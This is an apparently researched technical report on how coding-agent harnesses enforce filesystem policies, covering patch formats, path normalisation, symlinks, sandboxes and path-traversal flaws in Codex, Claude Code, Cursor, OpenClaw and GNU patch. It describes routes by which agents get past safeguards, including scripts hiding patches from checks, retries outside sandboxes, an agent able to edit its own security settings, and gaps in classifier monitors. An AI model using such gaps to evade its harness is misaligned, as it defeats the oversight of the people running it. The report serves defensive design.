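# Enforcing filesystem policy on agents that act through diffs, patches and code edits

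## What is a filesystem policy for a coding agent, and what does it have to know?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on someone's computer. It reads a project's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again until the task is done. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor. A filesystem policy is a set of rules about which files such an agent may read or write. Agents need such a policy because they usually run with the full permissions of the person who started them, so a mistaken action, or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or source file, can affect anything that person's account can access.

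The model itself never touches the disk. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the arguments for it. A second program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. This loop can turn hundreds of times in one session, according to Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of how agents misuse their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is the users' name for letting an agent run without approval prompts.)

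Most vendors put the policy in the harness because every action passes through it. An instruction in the prompt, such as a request to leave the project's history alone, is a weaker control. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that instructions influence what the model attempts, but only the harness's permission rules determine what it can do.

### Rules over paths

A rule in a filesystem policy pairs a path, or a pattern that covers many paths, with one of three outcomes. Allow lets the action proceed, deny blocks it, and ask holds it until a person answers. Rules often overlap, and harnesses resolve the overlap differently. Claude Code checks all deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific it is. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the last matching rule wins in that open-source harness, so exceptions come after the broad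 rule they modify. If a user denies a whole directory and then allows one folder inside it, the allow rule takes effect in OpenCode but not in Claude Code.

This report uses one small policy as an example from here on. The agent's workspace, the project directory it is supposed to work in, is /work/app. This directory is also a writable root, which means the policy allows writes anywhere under it except where a stricter rule, called a carve-out, applies. The only carve-out here makes /work/app/.git read-only. The policy denies writes everywhere outside /work/app, and the example does not cover reads.

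The example is close to what Codex does by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists .git and everything in it as read-only inside every writable root. Codex also counts temporary directories such as /tmp as part of the workspace, which the example leaves out. The .git directory deserves protection because the version-control program Git keeps the project's history there, and people use that history to restore damaged files. But it is an ordinary directory, and an agent can delete or overwrite it like any other, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

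### Three ways to change a version number

Now suppose that the agent has to raise the version number of the program in /work/app. It could do this with an edit tool, a tool built into the harness that changes the files its arguments or a patch identify. Claude Code's version takes a path, an old string and a new string, and swaps one string for the other. Anthropic requires the old string to match the file's text exactly and to occur only once, unless the call explicitly asks for every occurrence to change. In the example the call contains the path /work/app/src/version.py. The harness has the path before anything happens, and because its own code does the writing, it also knows that the call will change no second file. It compares one path with the policy and goes ahead. (Whether a path really leads to the file that it appears to identify is a further difficulty, to do with links and with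 the way paths are written.)

The version number may also appear in the README and in the change log, in which case a patch is handier. A patch is a text that lists changes to one or more files, and a program called the applier carries them out. Codex and OpenCode both offer a tool for this called apply_patch. The patch contains all three paths, but they are in heading lines among the lines of changed text, so the harness has to parse the patch exactly as the applier will to find them. OpenCode then checks each path. A single deny blocks the whole patch. If there is no deny, a single ask brings up a prompt. If the patch had also listed a file under /work/app/.git, none of its changes would go through.

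The agent could instead use the shell tool, which runs any command line the agent writes. The project may already have a script for the purpose, tools/release.py, which the agent can run. The only path in the command line is then the script's own. The files that the script will change may be named in its code, in a configuration file it reads, or nowhere until the script works them out as it runs. A release script may well also record the new version in Git, which is a legitimate reason to write under /work/app/.git.

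The policy is about files, but the harness receives text. Whoever enforces the policy can try to predict an action's effects from its text before it runs, which is called static extraction when the prediction is a list of files. Alternatively, they can let the action run and check each file access as it happens. Prediction is almost unnecessary for the edit tool and requires careful parsing for the patch. For the script, the text in the tool call may not contain enough information to predict which files it will affect.

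The ask outcome doesn't get around this, because the person asked to decide sees the same text. Zhong and colleagues show a case in which the user wanted one word replaced in one file, and Codex asked for approval of a chain of shell commands that tested whether the file existed, made the substitution and then searched the result. It also offered to let the substitution program edit any file in place without asking again. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" expires at the end of the session for a file edit but is permanent within the project for a shell command, whose effects are harder to read.

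### The safeguards in use

Zhong and colleagues sort the existing safeguards into three kinds: path rules on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes.

Path rules work well on edit tools because the harness implements those tools and can check every call. But they cover only part of an agent's work, because built-in tools offer a fixed set of operations and the agent needs the shell to run compilers, test runners, package managers and Git. Some designers now argue for agents that have only a shell. Claude Code has moved slightly in that direction by leaving its dedicated search tools out of the default set on macOS and Linux, where the model searches with shell commands instead.

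A filter compares the command line with patterns, so that a user can allow "git status" and deny "git push", for example. Zhong and colleagues object that a filter classifies a command's text, not its effects. Many different commands can delete a file, and one program can do harmless or harmful things depending on its arguments and surroundings. Their evidence comes from 290 public reports of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in Claude Code, telling users that a deny rule on a command covers the usual way of calling a program and is not a security boundary around it. Claude Code partly closes the gap by applying its path rules to some file commands that it recognises in the shell, and to files into which a command redirects its output. Those rules don't apply to files that a Python script opens on its own, as release.py does.

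A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a process and every process it starts. These limits don't depend on how the command is worded. Under the example policy, release.py would run normally until it tried to write under /work/app/.git, and that write would fail. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, so harnesses tend to make them optional or provide a way to bypass them.

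The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, warns that the file tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Zhong and colleagues drew up the comparison below from documentation and code as of spring 2026. Its columns on project files, outside files and users' rules cover only built-in tools, so the restrictions they list may not apply to the shell.

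| Harness | Writes inside the project | Files outside the project | Users' own rules | Default command filter | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask | ask | per path and tool | about 150 rules | opt-in (Bubblewrap) |
| Codex CLI | allow | ask for reads, deny writes | none | 120 rules | on, with fallback (Landlock) |
| OpenCode | allow | ask | per path and tool | 10 rules | none |
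| Gemini CLI | ask | deny | per tool | 75 rules | opt-in (Docker) |
| Cursor | allow | allow | best-effort blocklist | none | on, with fallback (Landlock) |
| VS Code Copilot | ask | deny | none | 122 rules | opt-in (Bubblewrap) |

Bubblewrap and Landlock confine processes on Linux, and Docker runs them in containers. "Fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside.

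The six vendors rely on different safeguards. Cursor puts almost no limits on its built-in tools and relies on the sandbox for the rest. OpenCode has no sandbox, so its control over shell commands depends entirely on reading the command text correctly. Copilot has the most filter code of the four harnesses for which Zhong and colleagues could count lines, with 122 rules in about 5,600 lines. Claude Code's default rules are closed. The last column matters most for the release script. In OpenCode, a rule that denies edits under /work/app/.git would stop the edit tool, but the script could still write there.

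The vendors' pages show that parts of the table are already out of date. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. To be asked before every write, the user now has to choose Manual mode. The sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, and Anthropic notes that even when it is on, the model may retry a failed command outside it if the permission mode and the user's rules allow.

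On Linux, Codex now uses Bubblewrap together with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters the requests a program can make to the operating system. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also describes profiles in which users can make chosen paths unreadable, so the table's "none" no longer holds for users' own rules. OpenAI requires approval for edits outside the workspace, whereas the table lists such edits as refused. OpenCode has loosened its default policy, which as of November 2026 allows access outside the project, and users who want a prompt have to add a rule. The rows for Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code Copilot describe those tools as of spring 2026.

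### The standard for watching effects

The reference monitor is computer security's long-standing standard for checking accesses rather than predicting them. It is a component that checks every access, cannot be tampered with by the programs it controls, and is small enough for people to verify. Security engineers call checking every access complete mediation.

Path rules on edit tools fall short of complete mediation because release.py's file accesses never pass through them. A command filter receives the command that starts the script, but none of the script's file accesses. A sandbox comes much closer because the operating system handles each request to open a file, but it covers only the processes inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, so a sandbox setting that bans reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool, which follows the permission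 rules instead. OpenAI describes a single boundary in Codex for both built-in file operations and the commands the agent starts.

Tampering is also a practical concern. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of a coding agent that could modify its own security settings. Codex guards against this by keeping its .codex folder read-only, like .git, where one exists in a writable root. No sandbox fully meets the standard for size, because it depends on an operating-system kernel far too large to verify in full.

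Auto mode relies on a language-model classifier, which may well catch harmful commands that no pattern anticipates and spares the user many prompts. But it can't guarantee that nothing under /work/app/.git changes, as the example policy requires. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that traditional monitors behave predictably, whereas one based on a language model might refuse forbidden actions 99% of the time and leave an attacker the other 1% to exploit. Anthropic also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

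A proper monitor would give that guarantee when release.py tried to open a file under .git for writing, whatever text had started the script. The path is known by then, but the purpose still isn't, because the request to the kernel looks much the same whether the script is recording a new version or damaging the project's history. Christodorescu and colleagues connect this with what security researchers call the semantic gap, the distance between the events a low-level check can detect and the meaning the policy's author intended. The example policy blocks both writes, so someone has to grant an exception for the release to go ahead.

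## How are the affected files read out of a patch?

To find the paths in a patch, a harness has to distinguish the header lines from the surrounding file content and work out what each header means. The three relevant formats are the unified diff, Git's extended version of it, and the apply_patch format of OpenAI's Codex.

### Unified diffs and Git's additions

A unified diff gives each file two header lines. The line starting with `---` has the file's old name, and the line starting with `+++` has the new name. Blocks of removed, added and unchanged lines follow. If the patch creates the file, the old name is `/dev/null`, which stands for no file.

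The old and new names in a patch may differ, so the applier must choose which file to edit. The traditional Unix applier, a program called patch, uses the file given on the command line if there is one. Otherwise, according to the Linux manual page *patch(1)*, it collects candidates from the old name, the new name and sometimes a separate "Index:" line. It ignores any name with too few slashes for the strip option, which removes leading directories. According to the GNU manual, patch then takes the first candidate if it is following the POSIX standard and the "best" one otherwise. In an older manual distributed by DragonFly BSD (1997), the choice depends on which candidate files exist, and an environment variable switches between the two rules. If no candidate fits, patch asks the user for a name.

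The same diff can change different files on two computers. A harness could list every file that the patch might affect, but it would sometimes block a patch because of a file that the patch would not have changed.

Git's format removes some of this guesswork. Each file's changes start with a "diff --git" line that gives both names, with the prefixes a/ and b/. Git's documentation lists further header lines that can follow, for renames, copies, deletions, new files and changes of file mode. A rename that leaves the text unchanged needs no minus and plus headers. The documentation gives the example of a patch that swaps two files through two renames, and a program that looked only for minus and plus headers would find no affected files in it. The rename and copy lines omit the a/ and b/ prefixes, and Git puts quotation marks around names with unusual characters, so a checker has to reduce several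 spellings to one path.

A file mode is a six-digit number that encodes a file's type and permissions. Mode 100644 means an ordinary file, and 120000 means a symlink, a directory entry that redirects to another path. The symlink's "content" in the patch is that path. A new symlink looks like any other new file in a list of names, so a checker for Git's format has to read the modes too.

Codex has a helper for Git diffs, in *apply.rs* on docs.rs. The helper uses a text pattern to collect both file names from every "diff --git" line, and Git applies the patch. Codex uses the list to register files with Git before it undoes a patch. "Best-effort" results are acceptable for that step, according to a comment in the code, but a policy check needs to read the patch more strictly.

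### The apply_patch format

Codex's own format is much smaller. The description given to the model in OpenAI's *Add apply_patch tool (#2303)* calls it "easy to parse and safe to apply". The grammar in OpenAI's source code has three operations, Add File, Delete File and Update File, each with a path in its header. An update may also have a "Move to" line with a new path. The format has no syntax for copies, file modes or symlinks.

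Here is a patch for the example project in /work/app. It adds one file, updates the README, moves a.txt up and out of the project directory under a new name, and deletes old.txt.

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Add File: src/new.py
+VERSION = "1.1"
*** Update File: README.md
@@
-Version 1.0
+Version 1.1
*** Update File: a.txt
*** Move to: ../b.txt
@@
-draft
+final
*** Delete File: old.txt
*** End Patch
```

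The move also changes a line of text because the parser rejects an update without any changed lines, although the published grammar allows such an update.

### From the tool call to a map of changes

OpenAI's published source code shows how Codex turns this text into a list of changes. In the July 2025 version, Codex first checks whether the agent's command applies a patch. It recognises two forms, apply_patch with the patch as its only argument and a bash script that starts with apply_patch, and classifies every other command as not a patch. In a script, the patch arrives as a heredoc, a shell notation that passes the lines below a command to that command as input. Codex parses the script with a bash grammar and extracts the heredoc's text.

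The parser then checks the opening and closing markers and reads the operations one by one. Codex joins each path to the working directory without resolving "..", so ../b.txt becomes /work/app/../b.txt. For each update, Codex opens the existing file, finds the lines that the patch replaces and computes the new text. It reports an error if it can't find those lines, so this step depends on the disk as well as the patch.

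The result is a map from paths to changes. For the example it contains the following.

| Operation | Path in the patch | Joined path | Effect | Inside /work/app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | src/new.py | /work/app/src/new.py | creates the file | yes |
| Update | README.md | /work/app/README.md | changes the file | yes |
| Update with move (source) | a.txt | /work/app/a.txt | removes the file | yes |
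| Update with move (destination) | ../b.txt | /work/app/../b.txt | writes the file | no |
| Delete | old.txt | /work/app/old.txt | removes the file | yes |

The patch affects five paths, but the map has only four entries, one for each operation, because Codex stores the move's destination as a field inside the entry for a.txt. The applier carries out the move by writing the new text to the destination and then removing the original, so the policy has to permit both the write and the removal. The joined destination, /work/app/../b.txt, is equivalent to /work/b.txt, which is outside the workspace, and the example policy denies the write. The applier also creates missing parent directories such as src. The map omits these, but a checker can derive them from the paths.

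If the applier fails halfway, it leaves the earlier changes in place and never makes the later ones. The list of affected files then includes files that were not changed, which does no harm to a policy check.

### When the list of paths is complete

The patch can affect only the five paths if four conditions hold: the format is closed (the parser recognises every operation the applier can perform), the checker reads every field that contains a path, the checker and the applier parse the text the same way, and both use the same working directory. OpenAI's published change history shows how easily some of these conditions can fail.

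The apply_patch format is closed, meaning its parser rejects the whole patch when it meets an unknown header. Tools that read plain diffs are more permissive. The manual for patch calls the text before a diff "leading garbage", and the program searches it only for file names and a few other details. A checker that did the same would skip Git's rename lines, and Git would then carry out the renames unchecked. A checker would also miss any new operation added to the applier but not to the checker, unless it refuses whatever it doesn't recognise.

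Reading every field matters most for moves. A checker that read the map's four keys but not the destination field would approve the example patch, because the only forbidden path is in that field. The same applies to copies in Git's format.

The easiest way to make the checker and the applier parse a patch alike is to have them share code, as they do in Codex, where both call the same parsing function. According to OpenAI's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to this part of Codex, the harness originally worked out the new text of each file, turned the result into a unified diff and ran the patch program on it once the user had accepted. The user therefore approved one format, while a separate program with its own rules applied another. OpenAI removed that dependency in April 2025 so that users would no longer need patch on their computers. The change also removed a second parser between the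 check and the write, which may matter more for policy than the easier installation.

The checker and the applier can still disagree about what counts as a patch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model often included the heredoc markers in a call that did not go through a shell, so the markers arrived as part of the patch. In June 2025 OpenAI made the parser strip them, but worried that including them would become a de facto standard that a separate apply_patch program would not understand. Such a mismatch is more serious for a policy when the applier accepts text that the checker doesn't recognise, because changes then happen without a check. If the checker accepts text that the applier rejects, the harness has only checked changes that never happen.

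Misspellings caused a similar problem, because some models occasionally call "applypatch", without the underscore. OpenAI began recognising the misspelling in the direct form of the call on 11 August 2025 but forgot the heredoc form, which it added nine days later. This was more a nuisance than a danger, because no program with either name was installed at the time, so an unrecognised call would fail.

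In another case, a model sent a patch as the whole shell command without calling apply_patch. Codex didn't classify this as a patch, so bash tried to run the text as a script and sometimes created files named "," or "{". No header in the patch contained those names, so even a careful reading of the patch would not have identified the files bash created. Since September 2025, Codex has detected this case and returned an error to the model.

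A checker can read a path correctly from a patch and still identify the wrong file if it uses a different working directory from the applier. For example, if the checker joins ../b.txt to /work/app/src while the applier runs in /work/app, the checker gets /work/app/b.txt, which the policy allows, but the applier writes /work/b.txt, which the policy doesn't allow. Codex had several bugs like this. In May 2025, OpenAI fixed one that appeared when a session's working directory differed from the directory where the user had started the program. Codex read a file's old text relative to one directory and wrote the result relative to the other, so if both contained a readme, a patched copy of one could overwrite the other. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had changed the map to hold only absolute paths, but the code that read the old text still used relative ones.

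Another bug affected only the destinations of moves. From September 2025, Codex recognized commands that change directory and then apply a patch, but it resolved a move's destination against the original directory instead of the new one. In the reported case, the agent was working in a Git worktree, a second checkout of the project in its own directory, and Codex resolved the destination inside the main checkout. A fix in November 2025 made Codex resolve the destination against the same directory as the rest of the patch.

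When the files are on another machine, the checker and applier need to use the same disk as well as the same directory. OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026) describes an April 2026 change that routes patches through the filesystem of whichever environment the agent is using. The listed follow-up work includes examining more closely how Codex verifies deletions and updates in advance when that environment is remote.

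### From intercepted commands to a real tool

Most of these repairs concern how Codex recognises a call and works out its directory, and fewer concern the grammar of the patch itself. This is partly because apply_patch was a "virtual" command until August 2025. Models wrote it in the shell tool as if it were a program, and the harness intercepted it before any shell ran, so the harness had to recognise every way a model might write the call. OpenAI kept adding cases after that, including commands for PowerShell, the Windows shell, in November 2025 and markers with extra spaces in January 2026.

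OpenAI made apply_patch a real tool on 15 August 2025. It cited "a number of issues and reports" with the virtual command and said that in informal testing the tool was critical for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Codex passes the tool's only argument, the text of the patch, and the session's working directory to the same code that handles the shell form, so the extraction is the same. But the harness no longer has to find the patch inside a shell script or guess which directory the script has changed to.

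A tool call covers only the patches that the model sends directly. On 24 August 2025 OpenAI also made apply_patch a program that other programs can run. The stated reason was a known limitation of interception. If the model wrote and ran a Python script that called apply_patch, the harness had "no insight as to what the model is trying to do". The script would also fail, because no program called apply_patch existed. Codex now creates a temporary directory with an entry named apply_patch and adds the directory to PATH. On Unix the entry is a symlink to Codex, which applies patches when started under that name.

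This solves only half of the stated problem. The script now works, but the harness still receives a command that runs a Python file, so the patch inside is still hidden from it. The old arrangement was stricter in one respect, because a hidden patch could not be applied at all. Now it can be applied, under the same limits as any other script, chiefly the sandbox if one is on.

A week after introducing the tool, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a version that accepts the patch as raw text, because wrapping it in JSON required awkward escape characters, according to OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2025). In May 2026 it removed the JSON version. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Deletes Function-Style apply_patch*, welcomes the removal because it leaves "exactly one code path to audit", and advises users who have their own checks before tool calls to verify that these still run. The tool itself does now have one code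 path, but OpenAI had deliberately kept the standalone program a month earlier, so an organisation that checked only the tool calls would miss any patch that a script applies.

Other harnesses can use the same format with different limits. According to the documentation page *apply patch*, OpenClaw accepts both relative and absolute paths but confines edits to the workspace unless the user turns that restriction off.

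For developers who build their own harness, OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes a version that needs almost no extraction. Each call creates, updates or deletes one file, and the path has its own field. The example patch would become five calls with one path each. Because there is no move operation, the move would become one call to create ../b.txt and another to delete a.txt. The developer has to keep paths inside the permitted directories and decide whether a failed call should undo the others.

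That second decision affects policy because a harness that judged the five calls separately would refuse to create ../b.txt but might still delete a.txt, losing the file's contents. The single patch keeps both effects together in one move, so the harness can refuse them at once. OpenCode's rule that one denied path blocks the whole patch has the same advantage.

### Names and files

Even a complete list of the names in a patch's headers doesn't determine which files the applier will open. The checker has to simplify a path like /work/app/../b.txt before comparing it with a rule. README.md may be a symlink to a file elsewhere, or a hard link to a file that also has a name outside the workspace. Codex once approved patches by checking whether every listed path was writable, but links made that check unreliable, so OpenAI moved the applier into the sandbox in July 2025. A patch in Git's format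 can also create a symlink itself, and so change where a path leads after the checker has read it.

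## How is a file path compared with the policy, and what is path traversal?

The checker has to compare each file name from an edit call or a patch with the paths in the rules. This takes care because a single file can have many names. For a program running in /work/app, the paths README.md, ./README.md, src/../README.md and /work/app/README.md normally all lead to the same file.

### The comparison step by step

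Codex had a compact version of this check in 2025, which is preserved in *safety.rs* in AGCodex, a fork (a separately maintained copy) of Codex. The check first makes each relative path absolute, just as ../b.txt became /work/app/../b.txt in the earlier patch's move.

The next step, lexical normalisation, removes "." and ".." by treating the path as text, without looking at the disk. The check reads the components (the names between the slashes) from left to right and builds a new path from them. It skips ".", and at ".." it removes the last component it kept. For /work/app/../b.txt, it keeps work and app, drops app when it reaches "..", and adds b.txt, which gives /work/b.txt. This also works for files that don't exist yet, such as those a patch is about to create.

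The check must join the path to the working directory before normalising it. If it normalised ../b.txt first, the ".." would have no component to remove and would disappear. The joined path would then be /work/app/b.txt, which is inside the workspace, although the real destination is outside it.

The check then compares the normalised path with each writable root, component by component. The path is inside a root if it begins with all of the root's components in the same order. If it is, the check looks for a carve-out that covers it. The example policy gives these results:

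| Path in the call | Normalised path | Rule that applies | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/version.py | /work/app/src/version.py | /work/app is writable | allow |
| src/../README.md | /work/app/README.md | /work/app is writable | allow |
| .git/config | /work/app/.git/config | /work/app/.git is read-only | deny |
| ../b.txt | /work/b.txt | none | deny |
| /work/app-old/notes.txt | /work/app-old/notes.txt | none | deny |

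The user's settings determine what happens after a failed comparison. In the 2025 version of Codex, a patch failed the comparison if any of its paths, including the destination of a move, was outside the writable area. Codex then asked the user, or rejected the patch if the user had chosen never to be asked. If every path passed, Codex approved the patch without asking, but only on a system where it could run the applier in a sandbox. If the user had chosen to be asked only after a failure, Codex approved any patch that it could run in a sandbox, whatever the result of the comparison.

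### Names that look alike

The last row of the table shows why the check compares components. "/work/app-old" begins with "/work/app", so comparing characters would place the old copy of the project inside the workspace. Comparing components treats app-old and app as different names. Rust, the programming language OpenAI used to write Codex, has a function for paths that compares whole components and a similar one for ordinary text that compares characters, so a programmer can easily pick the wrong one. Adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing text also works, as long as both paths are normalised and the check handles the root itself separately.

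Claude Code made this mistake in versions before 0.2.111, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Those versions compared the opening characters of paths, so a neighbouring directory whose name began with the workspace's name could pass the check.

Comparing paths component by component still treats names as different whenever their characters differ. Filesystems on macOS and Windows usually ignore letter case, so README.md and readme.md are one file there but two files on most Linux systems. Cursor protects some of its own settings files from changes by the agent. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), its check in versions up to 1.6.23 was case-sensitive even where the filesystem was not, so it could fail to recognise a protected file. Version 1.7 fixed the flaw in the editor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) describes a similar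 flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, which needed a separate fix.

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, causes a similar problem. The é in "Café" can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *File problems in iOS 10.3 and macOS 10.13* (2017), Apple's older filesystem, HFS+, converts every name to a standard form, while its successor, APFS, stores the spelling it receives. The case-insensitive variant of APFS treats both spellings of é as the same name, but the case-sensitive variant treats them as different names. The correct comparison on a Mac therefore depends on which filesystem and variant the disk uses.

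The harm from a wrong comparison depends on the kind of rule. If a comparison is too strict and misses an allow rule, the harness blocks a legitimate write or asks about it, which is a nuisance. If it misses a carve-out, the write goes ahead under the broader rule. Always ignoring case would be too permissive, because on Linux it would accept /work/App as the workspace. When the filesystem is unknown, a checker should therefore match carve-outs loosely and writable roots exactly.

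### Path traversal in older patch programs

Path traversal means leaving the permitted directory through a path that typically contains ".." or is absolute. MITRE classifies it as "Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory". This correctly places the fault in the program that doesn't check where the path leads, since ".." is legitimate in a path.

Patch appliers had this problem long before coding agents, because people often apply patches from strangers. In February 2011, *Do not let a malicious patch create files above current directory* (Meyering, 2011) made GNU patch stop with an error at any file name that was absolute or had ".." as a component. This rule is cruder than Codex's comparison, because it refuses harmless paths such as src/../README.md and absolute paths to files in the current directory. But it is easier to implement correctly, since it needs no normalisation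 or list of roots.

The rule of ignoring such destination names reached a stable release in September 2012. Grünbacher (2012), in *GNU patch version 2.7 released*, listed it among the changes, along with support for the renames and copies in Git's patch format. Renames and copies gave patches a new way to name a destination, which the rule evidently didn't fully cover. In January 2015, Bonaccorso (2015), in *CVE Request*, asked for a CVE number for a path traversal flaw involving file renames. A separate flaw involving symlinks already had one. Red Hat's *CVE-2015-1395* (2015) lists the rename flaw in versions before 2.7.3 that support Git-style patches. According to Debian's *CVE-2015-1396*, the first fix for the symlink flaw was incomplete, and the flaw lasted until version 2.7.4.

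At about the same time, Hamano (2015), in *apply*, changed Git's own applier, git apply, to reject by default any patch that affects files outside the working area, "as a mistake (or a mischief)". The working area is the project's checked-out files or, when someone uses git apply as a substitute for patch, the current directory. Hamano noted that Git itself produces no such patches unless the user deliberately chooses unusual path prefixes, so the refusal hardly affects ordinary users. Git still has this default, but its manual describes an option that turns it off when git apply is used in place of patch. A harness that relies on the refusal therefore has to control the options passed to git apply as well as the patch.

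### The OpenClaw fixes

OpenClaw, the open-source agent with a tool modelled on Codex's apply_patch, had a similar flaw in February 2026. GitHub's *GHSA-R5FQ-947M-XM57* (2026), a security advisory, covers versions up to 2026.2.13. When the agent ran without a sandbox, apply_patch did not keep its paths inside the workspace, so a patch could write or delete files elsewhere. The flaw mattered only if the tool was switched on, and according to the advisory, the practical risk depended on who could trigger it.

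The old code made each path absolute, normalised it and expanded "~", the usual abbreviation for the user's home directory. It then used the result without comparing it with anything, although a normalised path can still point outside the workspace. The fix, pull request 16405 (mbelinky, *security*), replaced that code with a call to a function that checks whether the path is inside the workspace. Its tests require the tool to refuse relative and absolute paths that lead outside, and to accept an absolute path that stays inside. GNU patch's blanket rule would have refused all three kinds of path.

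The fix changed only the code for runs without a sandbox. Sandboxed runs resolved paths in a separate function, and GitHub's *GHSA-h9xm-j4qg-fvpg* (2026) explains that apply_patch skipped a check in that function that OpenClaw's other file tools already made. A patch could therefore change files outside the workspace, in any directory the user had made writable to the sandbox. The flaw required the sandbox, apply_patch and a workspace-only setting to be on, along with a writable directory outside the workspace. Default installations were not at risk because the sandbox and apply_patch were both off. Version 2026.2.23 added the missing check.

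According to GitHub's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc* (2026), the code that reads image files mentioned in a prompt also omitted the workspace check. A month later, GitLab's *GHSA-cfp9-w5v9-3q4h* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's image tool could still read files in directories that were blocked for the other file tools.

In each of the later cases, OpenClaw already had a suitable check, but one route to the files didn't use it. The rename flaw in GNU patch was much the same. Every route to a write needs the same check, which is the requirement of complete mediation again, applied inside the harness. The dependable way to meet it is to have a single function that turns a requested name into a path the program may open, and to give tools no other way to get one. Otherwise, developers could forget the check whenever they add a tool or mode.

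### When rules overlap

The example policy has one carve-out, but policies can have more levels of nesting. OpenAI describes a Codex case in which /repo is writable, /repo/a is denied, and /repo/a/b is writable again. A file in /repo/a/b is inside all three directories, so the checker needs a way to choose which rule applies.

Codex applies the most specific matching rule. In OpenAI's *refactor*, pull request 14174, the code finds every rule whose path contains the requested file and picks the one with the most path components. Here that is the rule for /repo/a/b, so the write is allowed. A file directly in /repo/a matches only the first two rules, so the denial applies. If no rule matches, Codex gives no access. Two matching rules can tie only if they have the same path, in which case deny takes precedence over write, and write over read. A write rule therefore overrides a read-only exception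 for the same directory, which might surprise someone combining two sets of rules.

Anthropic's Claude Code applies deny rules first, so it would keep /repo/a/b closed. This order is less flexible, but users can add an allow rule without reopening something they have denied. Codex's order suits a project with one permitted folder inside a closed directory, but users must also read the narrower rules to know what a deny rule covers.

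Codex also accepts patterns in deny rules, such as one for every file whose name ends in .env. A pattern has no fixed number of components. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for matching files and list them before the sandbox starts. Users can limit how deep this search goes, but the rule then doesn't protect files below that depth.

A correct order of precedence doesn't help if the checker works from an incomplete copy of the rules. In early 2026 OpenAI was replacing Codex's older policy format with one that could express nested rules. Codex converted the new policy back to the old format for parts of the program that still used it. Some policies became a setting meant for computers where a sandbox outside Codex enforces the policy, and that setting couldn't list denied directories. The approval check for apply_patch used the converted policy. bolinfest (2026), in *safety*, explained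 in pull request 13445 that the check could therefore approve a write inside a directory the user had explicitly blocked.

The pull request, merged on 7 March 2026, passed the new policy directly to the check and made it test for denied directories before any broader write permission. A new test covers the case where the old format hides a blocked directory, and requires Codex to ask the user. Testing for denials first closes the gap but is too strict for OpenAI's own example, since /repo/a/b lies within a denied directory. The shared function in pull request 14174 handles that case correctly. According to OpenAI's *fix*, a few other approval checks still used the old format, and a further pull request had to move them off it.

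Codex now guards against the same loss when it chooses a sandbox on Linux. It converts the policy to the old format and back, and allows the older Landlock sandbox only if the policy still means the same thing. Nested rules like those for /repo fail this test, so Codex uses Bubblewrap for them. If a system can't enforce such a policy at all, Codex rejects the policy.

### The limit of lexical normalisation

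All these comparisons work on names, and UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* note that "a path string is not a filesystem boundary." Lexical normalisation gives a file's exact location only if no links are involved. Removing "shared/.." from a path is correct if shared is an ordinary directory. If shared is a symlink to a directory elsewhere, the operating system follows the link first, and ".." then means the parent of that other directory.

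## Why can a permitted path lead to a forbidden file?

Lexical normalisation goes wrong at links because the filesystem stores a file's name separately from its contents. On Unix-like systems, each file has one record, called an inode, which is identified by a number. The inode holds the file's permissions and the location of its contents, but not its name. Directories are lists that pair each name with an inode number.

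One inode can have several equivalent names, called hard links, so a change made to the file through one name shows up under all of them. The names can be in different directories but must be on the same filesystem. A symlink is a separate small file that contains another path, which may lead to a different disk or to nothing.

A harness that refused every link would often interfere with ordinary development work. Developers use symlinks to share a directory between projects, and the package manager pnpm can use hard links so that many projects share one stored copy of a library.

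### From a path to a file

Path resolution means following a path on the disk, including any links, to the file it reaches. The kernel does this whenever a program opens a file by its path. It starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash and at the working directory otherwise, then looks up one component at a time. At a symlink, it substitutes the path stored in the link and continues. At "..", it moves to the parent of the directory it has actually reached.

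Suppose the example project in /work/app contains three links. "shared" is a symlink to /data/team, "history" is a symlink to the project's own .git directory, and notes.txt and /home/ana/notes.txt are hard links to the same file. The table applies the example policy first to the text of each path and then to the file the path reaches.

| Path in the call | Result as text | Result on disk | Verdict on the text | Verdict on the file |
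|---|---|---|---|---|
| src/version.py | /work/app/src/version.py | /work/app/src/version.py | allow | allow |
| shared/plan.txt | /work/app/shared/plan.txt | /data/team/plan.txt | allow | deny |
| shared/../plan.txt | /work/app/plan.txt | /data/plan.txt | allow | deny |
| history/config | /work/app/history/config | /work/app/.git/config | allow | deny |
| notes.txt | /work/app/notes.txt | /work/app/notes.txt | allow | depends on the name |

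In shared/../plan.txt, the kernel follows ".." from /data/team up to /data, although the path as written stays in the workspace. The path history/config never leaves the workspace, but it reaches the carve-out under a name that no rule mentions. The path notes.txt resolves to the location it names, but writing to it still changes a file that Ana keeps in her home directory.

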